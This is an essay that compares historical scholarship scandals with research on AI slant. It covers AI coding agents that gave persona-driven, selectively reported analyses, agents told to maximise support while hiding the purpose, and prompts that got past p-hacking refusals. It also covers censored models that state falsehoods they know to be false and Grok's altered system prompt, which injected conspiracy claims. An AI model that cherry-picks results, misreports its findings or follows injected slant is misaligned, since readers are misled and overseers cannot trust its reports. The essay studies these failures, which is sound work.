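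Outside the probate records, Lindgren's catalogue includes eight seemingly independent errors, all favouring Bellesiles's thesis. In one, he mistook a company's plan to ship "Armes ffor 100 men" to Massachusetts for a count of every gun in a colony of a thousand people. In another, he quoted Ole Rynning's advice that Norwegian emigrants should bring good rifles, but left out the words "partly for personal use" and told readers that Rynning had not mentioned any need for self-protection. Eight out of eight gives a likelihood ratio of about 110 to 1 in favour of an agenda, which would raise an initial probability of 1 in 100 to slightly better than even. This overstates the evidence, because critics found these errors while looking for claims that the sources did not support.

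To avoid a charge of picking his examples, Lindgren took nine claims that Bellesiles had made in a single magazine interview, and he found all nine false. The Emory committee had a better safeguard against selection, because its research assistant recounted a whole table of militiamen and their guns in four different years. Compared with the recount, Bellesiles's figures gave slightly too few guns per man in 1803 and 1830, and slightly too many in 1810 and 1820. An even split among four errors favours the honest author by about 8 to 1. The committee called the differences inconsequential, so they are weak evidence of how he handled the material that mattered most to him. But this was the committee's only complete recount, and the errors in it did not lean either way.

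The committee's work also shows that it can be hard to tell which side an error favours. In Plymouth County in 1858–59, the assistant found guns in 9 of 100 inventories, while Bellesiles had given 19.2% for the rural northern coast. Bellesiles argued that gun ownership rose before the Civil War, so this apparent overcount helped his thesis as much as an undercount in 1770, even though it looks like an error against it. In Suffolk County, which includes Boston, the assistant found guns in 7.5% of inventories from 1830–31, while Bellesiles had given 20.8% for the urban northern coast. Those years fall in the middle of the change he described, so an auditor could argue that the error helped his thesis or hurt it.

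Katz and colleagues reached different conclusions about Bellesiles's intent for different parts of the evidence. They would not say that he had deliberately falsified the Vermont or Providence records. They saw no outright deception in his militia material, but they did find "abundant evidence of superficial and thesis-driven research", which amounts to a finding of slant but not of intent. They doubted his claim to have read San Francisco inventories that, according to local archivists, had burned after the 1906 earthquake.

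The committee found "evidence of falsification" only in the main probate table, and its strongest ground was Bellesiles's own reply to critics. The economic historian Alice Hanson Jones had published 919 inventories from 1774, in which guns were common. When critics pointed out that her data conflicted with his table, he replied that he had left the data out because colonial governments were handing out arms at the time, which would bias the count. Yet he had labeled the table "1765–1790" without mentioning a gap. He may have sincerely believed that those years were unrepresentative, but he knowingly left them out without telling his readers, which is stronger evidence of intent than 170 misread inventories.

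History News Network's *Bellesiles* accused the committee of dodging the only question that mattered, whether the mistakes were fraudulent. The complaint is too harsh on the Vermont and Providence findings, because one-sided misreadings could not have settled that question, however many there were. Bellesiles told reporters that he had "never fabricated evidence of any kind", according to AccessWDUN (2002), and he resigned from Emory at the end of that year. *Arming America* remains the only book to have been stripped of the Bancroft Prize. Nearly two decades later, The Week's *The historical profession's greatest modern scandal, two decades later* found historians still divided over whether he was a fraud, a sloppy scholar out of his depth or a political martyr.

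### The David Abraham affair

In *The Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (1981), David Abraham, a young Marxist historian at Princeton, argued that conflicts among Germany's industrialists, landowners and workers had left the republic unable to govern. Reviewers mostly praised his research, but in 1983 Henry Turner of Yale, who was writing his own book on German business and Hitler, publicly challenged Abraham to prove that two documents he had quoted existed.

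The charge of forgery, which would have settled the question of intent without counting errors, did not hold up. In *A Reply to Gerald Feldman* (1984), Abraham explained that both documents were in the archive and that he had named the wrong author for one and the wrong recipient for the other. He also quoted a letter in which Turner conceded that an unsigned memorandum in the archive closely resembled some of the quoted passages.

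The dispute then turned to the many smaller errors. Ulrich Nocken, a historian in Düsseldorf, spent long hours checking Abraham's sources in archives and libraries. He persuaded his former teacher, Gerald Feldman of Berkeley, who had recommended the book to its publisher in 1979. In *A Collapse in Weimar Scholarship* (1984), Feldman charged Abraham with "tendentious misconstruals, and outright inventions", and said he had personally read every document on which he criticised Abraham. Charles Maier, another historian who reviewed the book, saw a serious lapse in note-taking but did not think the errors discredited the book's argument.

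Turner later gave one example in the newsletter of the American Historical Association, where he printed translations of three letters from 1932 beside Abraham's version of them. In Abraham's book, the industrialist Paul Reusch tells the banker Hjalmar Schacht that he is "in complete sympathy with the National Socialists, though they are a bit tactless". Reusch's actual reply contains no such statement. He had agreed to help pay for an expert who would steer the Nazis towards an economic programme that business could accept. Abraham also wrote that Schacht was raising money to support the party, but Schacht was collecting it for a research office that he would supervise himself.

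Abraham blamed hurried note-taking. He had merged two of Reusch's letters, and in the second, from September 1932, Reusch wrote that Nazi tactlessness was one reason he was disappointed in a party with which he *had been* in complete sympathy. The explanation is believable, but the mistake turned a disappointed man into a sympathiser, on a page arguing that industrialists' support had been crucial to the Nazis' coming to power.

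In *On Professor Feldman's Insistence* (1984), Abraham argued that his errors had no consistent pattern, because correcting some of them hurt his argument while correcting many others strengthened it. If so, the count would suggest carelessness rather than an agenda. But he and his critics disagreed about what his argument was, and so about which errors helped it. His critics took the book to claim that big business had brought Hitler to power, and on that reading any error that made an industrialist sound too friendly to the Nazis helped Abraham. Abraham answered that he had described industrialists who turned to the Nazis without enthusiasm, because they had no alternative, and that making Reusch sound friendlier to the Nazis did not help that thesis. Nocken thought that one misdated document also helped Abraham's case, an idea Abraham called completely illogical. An auditor therefore has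 to write down what the author is trying to prove before sorting the errors.

Nobody had checked a respected book on Weimar in the same way, so there was no baseline for judging the number of errors in Abraham's. Abraham told *The New York Times* that every work contains errors and that he knew of no recent book that had received such scrutiny. This is a fair objection to inferring dishonesty from the number of mistakes, though it does not excuse the Reusch letter. Turner wrote of "many dozens" of comparable examples, and Abraham said that the published debate had refuted Turner.

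Princeton refused Abraham tenure, and Feldman wrote and telephoned other universities to dissuade them from hiring him. Historical Materialism's *Abraham's exile*, a sympathetic account, quotes the Princeton historian Lawrence Stone as saying that he had never seen such a witch hunt in forty years. Abraham left history and became a professor of law. His critics' hostility is a reason to ask how they chose what to check, though it does not make their corrections wrong. Abraham's material from East German archives might have served as a control, because as of 1984 nobody had checked how he had used it. In *A Response to David Abraham's "Reply"* (1984), Feldman wrote that he had no intention of checking, since what Abraham was likely to have done with those documents "should be obvious from his record".

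## Can an analysis be slanted when every step in it is sound?

An author can mislead readers without making any errors, by reporting only the accurate results that suit a conclusion. An auditor who counts one-sided errors would miss this selective reporting. The American tobacco industry used this strategy. In 1954, after research had linked smoking to cancer, the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the studies that suited the industry and questioned the others. The industry paid for some favourable research, but it also promoted honest work by independent scientists.

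### How accurate results mislead

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy mathematically. Scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, with a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. In each round, every scientist tries the treatment they currently think is better on a fixed number of patients and shares the results with colleagues. The scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers run no studies. They start out mildly sceptical of the new treatment, see results from some of the scientists and update by the same rule.

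In the simulations, a propagandist saw every scientist's results and passed on to the policymakers only those that made the new treatment look worse. The propagandist invented nothing and had no influence on the scientists. Even so, in many of the simulations the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

For example, suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time and each study has ten patients. By chance alone, about 37% of honestly run studies will have five or fewer successes. If scientists run 100 studies, the propagandist can fill a review with about 37 in which the new treatment did no better than the old one. The average success rate in those studies will be about 44%.

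Suppose a reader thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The 37 studies contain about 161 successes and 209 failures, so they leave the reader with odds of 1.5^48, or about 280 million to 1, in favour of 40%, which is the wrong answer. The full 100 studies, with about 600 successes and 400 failures, would give odds of about 1.5^200 to 1 in favour of the correct rate, 60%.

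The reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader treated the 37 studies as if nobody had selected them. Someone who knew that scientists had run 100 studies could work out the truth from the same review. If the treatment worked only 40% of the time, about 83 of the 100 studies would have had five or fewer successes, so finding only 37 is strong evidence that it works 60% of the time. The policymakers in the model never make this correction, so they are not perfectly rational. Few real readers could make it either, because a review's author seldom says how many studies they looked through.

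Policymakers in the model also hear from some scientists directly, creating what Weatherall and colleagues call a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. In the same example, if each study is scored by its successes minus its failures, a typical study scores +2. The propagandist passes on only the poor results, which add up to an average of −0.47 for every study the scientists run. If 20 scientists all test the new treatment, a policymaker who follows five of them gets +10 from the scientists and −9.4 from the propagandist in an average round, and slowly learns the truth. A policymaker who follows only four gets +8 from the scientists, and drifts towards the falsehood. If the treatment works 55% of the time instead of 60%, a policymaker has to follow 16 of the 20 to move towards the truth.

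The simulations showed the same pattern. Policymakers were harder to mislead when they followed more scientists, when the treatment's advantage was larger and when the studies were bigger. With 100 patients in each study, only about 3% of studies of a 60% treatment would record 50 or fewer successes, which leaves the propagandist little to pass on. Surprisingly, adding scientists often made policymakers easier to mislead. If policymakers still follow the same number of scientists, the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more unlucky results to choose from.

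A propagandist who pays for research and publishes only the convenient results does best by making each study as small as possible. With a budget for 1,000 patients, one large study would almost certainly show that the treatment works, but 1,000 studies of one patient each would produce about 400 accurate reports of failure.

Selecting evidence can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers took longer to accept the truth because the journalist gave the weaker case as much space as the stronger one.

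Policymakers in the main simulations could count the same study twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting reduced the propagandist's influence but left the pattern much the same. The model shows that selection alone can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how much selection delayed action on smoking.

### From many studies to many analyses

A single dataset can likewise produce a surplus of results, because each choice in the analysis can change the estimate. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents' estimates varied considerably because they made different choices, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares.

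Variation of this kind need not favour any conclusion, but it becomes a slant if analysts choose among the possible results according to what they already believe. There is some evidence that human researchers do this. In one large experiment, 73 teams received identical survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. George Borjas and Nate Breznau reanalysed the results and found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report that it reduced support, while teams in favour tended to report the reverse. Such studies usually record only each team's final results, so they provide little evidence of how beliefs affected the analysis.

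### The persona experiment

AI agents can log every step, which is why Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used them to study the problem. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree:

- Does immigration make people more or less willing to support the welfare state?
- Is coffee good or bad for health?
- Does using social media harm teenagers' mental health?
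- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body weight?

Each question had two opposed personas, each a short paragraph in the system prompt. On immigration, one persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted the laws relaxed and believed that immigration may even increase support for social programmes. On social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed in the effect and the other was sceptical. Every persona included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a result to reach.

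Twenty agents worked under each persona on each question, 160 in all. They ran on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds of ten, looking at the results of each round before starting the next. It then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The agents' findings followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, human teams on opposite sides had differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The agents on opposite sides differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. But the gap in statistical significance, measured by Z-statistics (how many standard errors an estimate lies from zero), was nearly nine times as large for the agents as for the humans.

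Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The opposed agents still disagreed by 0.8 points. This is good evidence that analysts' choices can create a gap even when the data contain no real effect. The researchers found similar gaps when they switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

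Reviewers found few serious faults. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%, and the comparisons above include only those. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed a sample of 40 without knowing that AI agents had done the work. Each analysis had three of these reviewers, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

"Sound" here means that most reviewers thought a competent researcher could defend the analysis. Individual reviewers passed only 69% of the analyses they saw, and their agreement with one another was weak. Another AI agent had checked the analyses beforehand and corrected some of the uncertainty calculations. However, the AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposed personas, so the gap doesn't seem to come from one side doing worse work.

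More importantly, the reviewers judged only a summary of the one model each agent had reported. Much like readers of a published article, they saw its variables, sample, controls and method, but not the other 99 models. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, the ability to find the truth, from integrity, which analysts compromise through motivated reasoning or p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). Reviewers who see only the chosen model can judge the analyst's competence but have little evidence about why the analyst chose it.

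### How the slant got in

In the first round, agents with opposed personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened each round as the agents used their earlier results to decide what to try next. It grew again at the end, when agents picked a main finding that fitted their persona better than the average of their last ten models did. The slant therefore came from both the analyses the agents chose to run and the result they chose to report.

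In two of the logs, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent started from the same result but interpreted it differently. Both ran a simple regression that pooled all the countries and found that more immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent noted "consistently negative" estimates and took them as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that other differences between countries might explain the result. It decided to add country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries and leave only changes within each one.

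Each response is defensible on its own. Countries do differ in ways that can distort a pooled comparison, and fixed effects are a standard remedy. But the same objection also applied to the estimate that the anti-immigration agent accepted. The judge in Irving's case treated this kind of double standard as evidence of intent, and he could see it because Irving had applied both standards in his own work. But someone reading one agent's final report would see a reasonable argument for its method and no sign that an agent with the opposite belief had accepted the result that this agent doubted.

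The pro-immigration agent's remedy wasn't a good way to get the answer it expected. Miao and colleagues compared the choices behind 4,392 models that had passed review, including some from agents with no stated belief. Models with country fixed effects were somewhat less likely than others to give a positive estimate. But an agent can slant an analysis without knowing which choices will produce the answer it expects. If it questions unwelcome results more readily than welcome ones, it will tend to keep searching until it finds a welcome one.

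Other choices mattered much more. Researchers can measure immigration as a stock (the share of the population born abroad) or a flow (the rate at which people arrive). Both are reasonable, but models that used stocks leaned strongly towards negative estimates, and models that used flows leaned towards positive ones. The odds that a model used flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents as for their opponents. Across all the choices the researchers compared, the more a choice favoured positive estimates, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it relative to their opponents (a correlation of 0.72).

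Of the 4,392 estimates, 71% were negative. An agent whose 100 models had the same mix would have about 29 positive estimates to choose from, much like the propagandist with 37 disappointing studies out of 100. The comparison isn't exact, because those studies were equally good tests of one treatment, whereas some ways of measuring immigration may answer the question better than others, so the average of all the models isn't necessarily correct. But a reader who sees one positive estimate and doesn't know about the 71 negative ones will be too confident in it.

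### Why other studies found weaker effects

Three other studies from 2026 gave AI analysts a belief or pressed them for a result: *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues), *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu), and *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues). In all three, a prompt that merely favoured one answer had little effect, while some instructions to search for a result had a large effect.

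| Study | Models | Task | Effect of a stated belief or a mild lean | Effect of an instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Four disputed questions; report one model out of 100 | Opposed beliefs produced 72% of the human gap on immigration | No such instruction |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | The same immigration question; write a plan, run models, give a verdict | No detectable change in estimates or verdicts | Verdicts of "support" rose from 10% to 90% for Claude, and from 15% to 25% for GPT |
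| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Three questions, each with a set quantity to estimate | Modest change | Support was 34 to 66 points more common under the strongest instruction than under a sceptical persona |
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex | Data from four published papers with null results | Modest change | Agents refused a plain request, but other prompts got round the refusal |

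The most informative comparison is with Alizadeh and colleagues, who used the same immigration data. They told 20 copies of each agent that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the average estimates barely moved. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, but the immigration personas also encouraged the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were "most credible and important". Each of the ten rounds also began with an instruction to "recall your perspective on this research question". An agent that reads this ten times could reasonably conclude that the user wants the belief to matter.

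The two studies also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide any tendency to pick a convenient one at the end. They compared agents that had an anti-immigration belief with agents that had no stated belief, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, which should produce a wider gap. But these differences can't fully explain why the results differed, because Miao's agents had already diverged before they chose a final model.

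Telling agents what to estimate doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Bertran and colleagues did so and found only a modest effect of belief, but Miao's gap persisted under the same restriction. The two studies also used different models, and nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same one. Most likely, a belief mentioned in passing has little effect, but repeated reminders combined with a free choice among 100 results can make it matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the sizes of these effects are more likely to change than how they arise.

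When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the number of runs whose conclusions supported the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18. Under the neutral prompt, some of its plans had included a rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. Under the new instruction, fewer plans contained a rule, and the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from 10 to 2. With no rule to satisfy, Claude could describe much the same mixture of results as support. A careful reader could catch this by comparing the conclusion with the estimates, but not when a report contains only one estimate.

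In their strongest prompt, Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to reveal the purpose of the exercise. An AI auditor read the complete record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 57% of the runs with this prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. Access to the full record evidently helps, though a crude search for support is probably easier to recognise than the gradual drift in Miao's experiment.

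Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions and found that both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. This is reassuring for cases where users openly ask for p-hacking, but it is less relevant to Miao's experiment, in which the agents received no improper request to refuse.

Without a belief to defend, an agent may give up attractive claims too easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, and the original papers' authors graded the results. Beforehand, 11 collaborators answered a question about whether the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick, and seven expected that it would. Both agents began with marketable claims but dropped them and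 reported negative results when the experiments went badly. In a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent also reported a negative result.

This is evidence against a general tendency to oversell, but it comes from very few runs, and the agents had no assigned view. The negative results also weren't sound, because the agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed attempts to the claim that no method could work. Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to gaming the assessment. But a weak negative result doesn't fit the team's definition of gaming, which was winning a high score with a marketable but unsupported result. A lean towards caution can still be a slant, and a check only for exaggerated success would miss it.

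### What a footnote audit misses

Evans and his assistants exposed Irving by following his footnotes to the original documents. The equivalent for a data analysis is to open the dataset, run the code and check whether it produces the reported number. This would catch an invented figure or a misused variable, but most of the analyses in Miao's experiment would pass, because the data were genuine, the methods were defensible and the code was meant to reproduce the result.

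Passing such a check can make a selected result look more trustworthy than it is. Miao and colleagues required each agent to submit a program that reproduced only its chosen model, with no comments and no code from the other 99 models. Those models remained in the experimenters' logs, but a reader with only the final program would have had no reason to suspect they existed.

A good footnote audit also looks for omissions. Evans compared Irving's sources with other documents on the same events, and critics of *Arming America* knew of 919 inventories that Bellesiles had left out. In both cases the missing evidence already existed in an archive or a publication. An unreported analysis may exist only in an agent's log, if anyone kept one, and human researchers rarely record every model they try. But anyone with the data can run the alternative analyses, whereas a historian can't recreate a lost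 document. Miao and colleagues propose doing this systematically with a statistic called the m-value, which shows where a reported result falls among the results of other defensible analyses.

When reviewers find no errors, an auditor can instead look for choices that push the answer in the same direction. The pro-immigration agents' preference for measuring immigration as a flow rather than a stock was part of such a pattern. To recognise the pattern, the auditor has to fit models with and without each choice to see which way it tends to push the answer. The auditor also needs many choices by the same analyst, or many runs of the same system, because a single report that measures immigration as a flow could come from a slanted analyst or from an honest one who thought flows were the better measure.

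## Have AI systems slanted accounts of history, and on whose behalf?

AI systems have given slanted accounts of history, and in the best-documented cases the slant served someone's purpose. The beneficiary may be a user, a government, the system's owner, or an outsider who writes text the model reads. The evidence of intent is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### When nobody asks for a slant

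Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* They compiled HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and wrote two short accounts of each event. The factual account follows mainstream scholarship, and the "revisionist" one follows a distortion promoted by a government or ideological movement. Historians would call most of these distortions negationism or propaganda, not revision. For the Holocaust, the factual account describes the systematic murder of about six million Jews, and the revisionist one repeats the deniers' claim that this was exaggerated or made up.

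A language model then turned each event into 11 neutral, realistic requests, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact check. Five mid-sized models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models compared each answer with the two accounts and voted on whether it was closer to the factual one. An answer could fail without containing a false statement if it left out or softened the worst of what had happened.

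| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests | Non-factual answers to requests for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Under neutral requests, the models hardly ever presented the revisionist account as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 0.8% of its non-factual answers and Mistral in 4.2%, or about one in 1,000 and one in 75 of all their answers, respectively. The usual fault was euphemism or omission, such as calling a famine that a state had engineered "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini more often treated the two accounts as equally valid. The models did worst when writing social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches. Their fact checks and textbook chapters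 were among the best.

Some of these failures look more like ignorance than slant. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster. Asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union that year, one model made up a dam burst. The label was false, but it didn't repeat the Soviet version, and the request hadn't specified the accident. The failure rate was 38% for the 50 events from Guinea, compared with 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do worse where there is little good material in English.

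The reference accounts have weaknesses too, because no professional historian helped to write them. One entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", although its factual account dates the event to 1968. The judging seems adequate for rough comparisons. On a sample of 30 answers, the judging models' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time. But all five tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to today's leading systems.

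### Users who want a partisan account

For the last column of the table, Ortu and colleagues kept the same events and formats but pushed for the revisionist version, for example by requesting a piece from a patriotic perspective or a post defending a country against "false accusations". The rate of non-factual answers rose to between 81% and 97%.

Ortu and colleagues call this a systemic failure, and the rise is too large to be explained by minor scoring problems. But the figures measure how often models complied with requests. An answer that set out the revisionist case without endorsing it also counted as a failure, and a teacher might have good reason to ask for an example of propaganda. The coding agents in Asher and colleagues' study were stricter and refused a plain request for p-hacking.

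Intent is easy to establish here because the user typed it into the request. The user isn't deceived, because they got what they asked for. But people who later read the museum label or newspaper article without seeing the request could be misled.

### Governments that regulate the developer

Chinese government measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. In a report on its 2025 enforcement campaign, China's internet regulator named companies that had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

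Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about protests and dissidents. They asked each model every question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

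The refusals don't seem to be just an innocent result of training on censored Chinese text. If they were, the Chinese models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less in English, but the gap between languages was far smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 questions that Pan and Xu had classed as less sensitive, so they weren't simply bad at Chinese politics. Pan and Xu don't claim that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 measures and came from an academic project, and either fact could explain its lower refusal rate.

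*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that ignorance does not explain the models' false answers. The researchers asked two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers and occasionally true ones. The researchers then trained the smaller model further on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the relevant facts it produced rose from 26% to 73%. The extra training had not taught it those facts, so they must already have been in its weights.

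The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer's truth almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. The court in Irving's case looked for evidence that he knew better, and this result is about as close to such evidence as a test of a model has come. It doesn't show how often Qwen models mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly.

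These findings also raise a doubt about HistoricalMisinfo, in which a fifth of the events are Chinese and one of the three judges was a larger Qwen3 model. That judge gave all five tested models their lowest rates of non-factual answers to neutral requests. It may have been lenient on all topics, and the majority vote limits its effect on the results, but a Chinese model is a questionable judge of accounts of events such as Tiananmen.

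The newest measurements suggest that Chinese models are shifting from refusing sensitive questions to answering them with the official position. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to current models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates them. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed the official position instead. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) had already described Qwen3 as broadly trained to give positive information about China as well as to withhold the negative. This slant is harder to notice than a refusal, because readers who are refused an answer know to look elsewhere.

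Ozerov's results aren't uniform. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and began listing the evidence. Some American models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Most models leaned further towards China when the question was in Simplified Chinese, and telling Chinese models that they were working for a company in the United States generally reduced the lean. His score counts agreement with official positions whether or not they are true, so it doesn't measure how often models made false claims.

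Other tests from the autumn of 2026 had similar results. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. In October, two companies that publish modified versions of Qwen released their own critical measurements. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no reply from the Qwen team and no independent replication as of 1 November.

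A state's influence can also spread to models outside its control. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carries over to models distilled from it. But Casademunt and colleagues found that one such model, built on Meta's Llama, produced falsehoods much less often than R1. How much of the slant carries over probably depends on the model being trained.

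The state's general intent is therefore on public record, but its part in any particular answer usually has to be inferred. There are exceptions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit covering 646 sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which a lack of information is unlikely to explain.

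### Owners and insiders

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers, but Musk had been promoting the claim. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI announced on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

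By xAI's own account, someone with access to the prompt wanted the slant. Who it was and whether anyone senior approved are separate questions. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* called the culprit's identity "a real mystery".

At about the same time, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Primary evidence is abundant, and deniers often make a show of rigour about facts they don't like. Nobody has shown that anyone told Grok to doubt the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", which someone had added with South Africa in mind, also affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust.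 If so, whoever wrote the instruction need not have had any view about the Holocaust.

Grok's own explanation was "a rogue employee's action", according to The Independent. A chatbot produces statements about its own workings in the same way as any other text, so this can't be treated as a confession. As of The Decoder's report on 19 May, xAI had not said whether the altered prompt caused the Holocaust reply. Two days later Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources on both subjects, so the replies did not come from a persistent agenda.

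An earlier instruction was worded in a way that made its purpose much plainer. In February 2025 users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reversed it. Yet The Decoder notes that in tests that April, Grok still avoided its old criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder infers that xAI may have had other means of control, such as further training, which is possible but can't be checked by anyone outside the company.

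In July, xAI instructed Grok, in a prompt that was public, to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was recommending Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His explanation has some merit, because a user had asked which twentieth-century figure would best handle the problem. But Czopek quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, who said that a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's replies. xAI's instructions and the user's provocative question probably both contributed, though neither explicitly asked for praise of Hitler.

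In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The Jewish Chronicle (2025) noted that this closely resembled David Irving's claims. Grok later withdrew the statement. French prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X and searched the company's offices in February 2026 (PBS, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). The reports don't identify any instruction behind the post, and it may have come from denialist writing in the training data or on the web.

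#### Grokipedia

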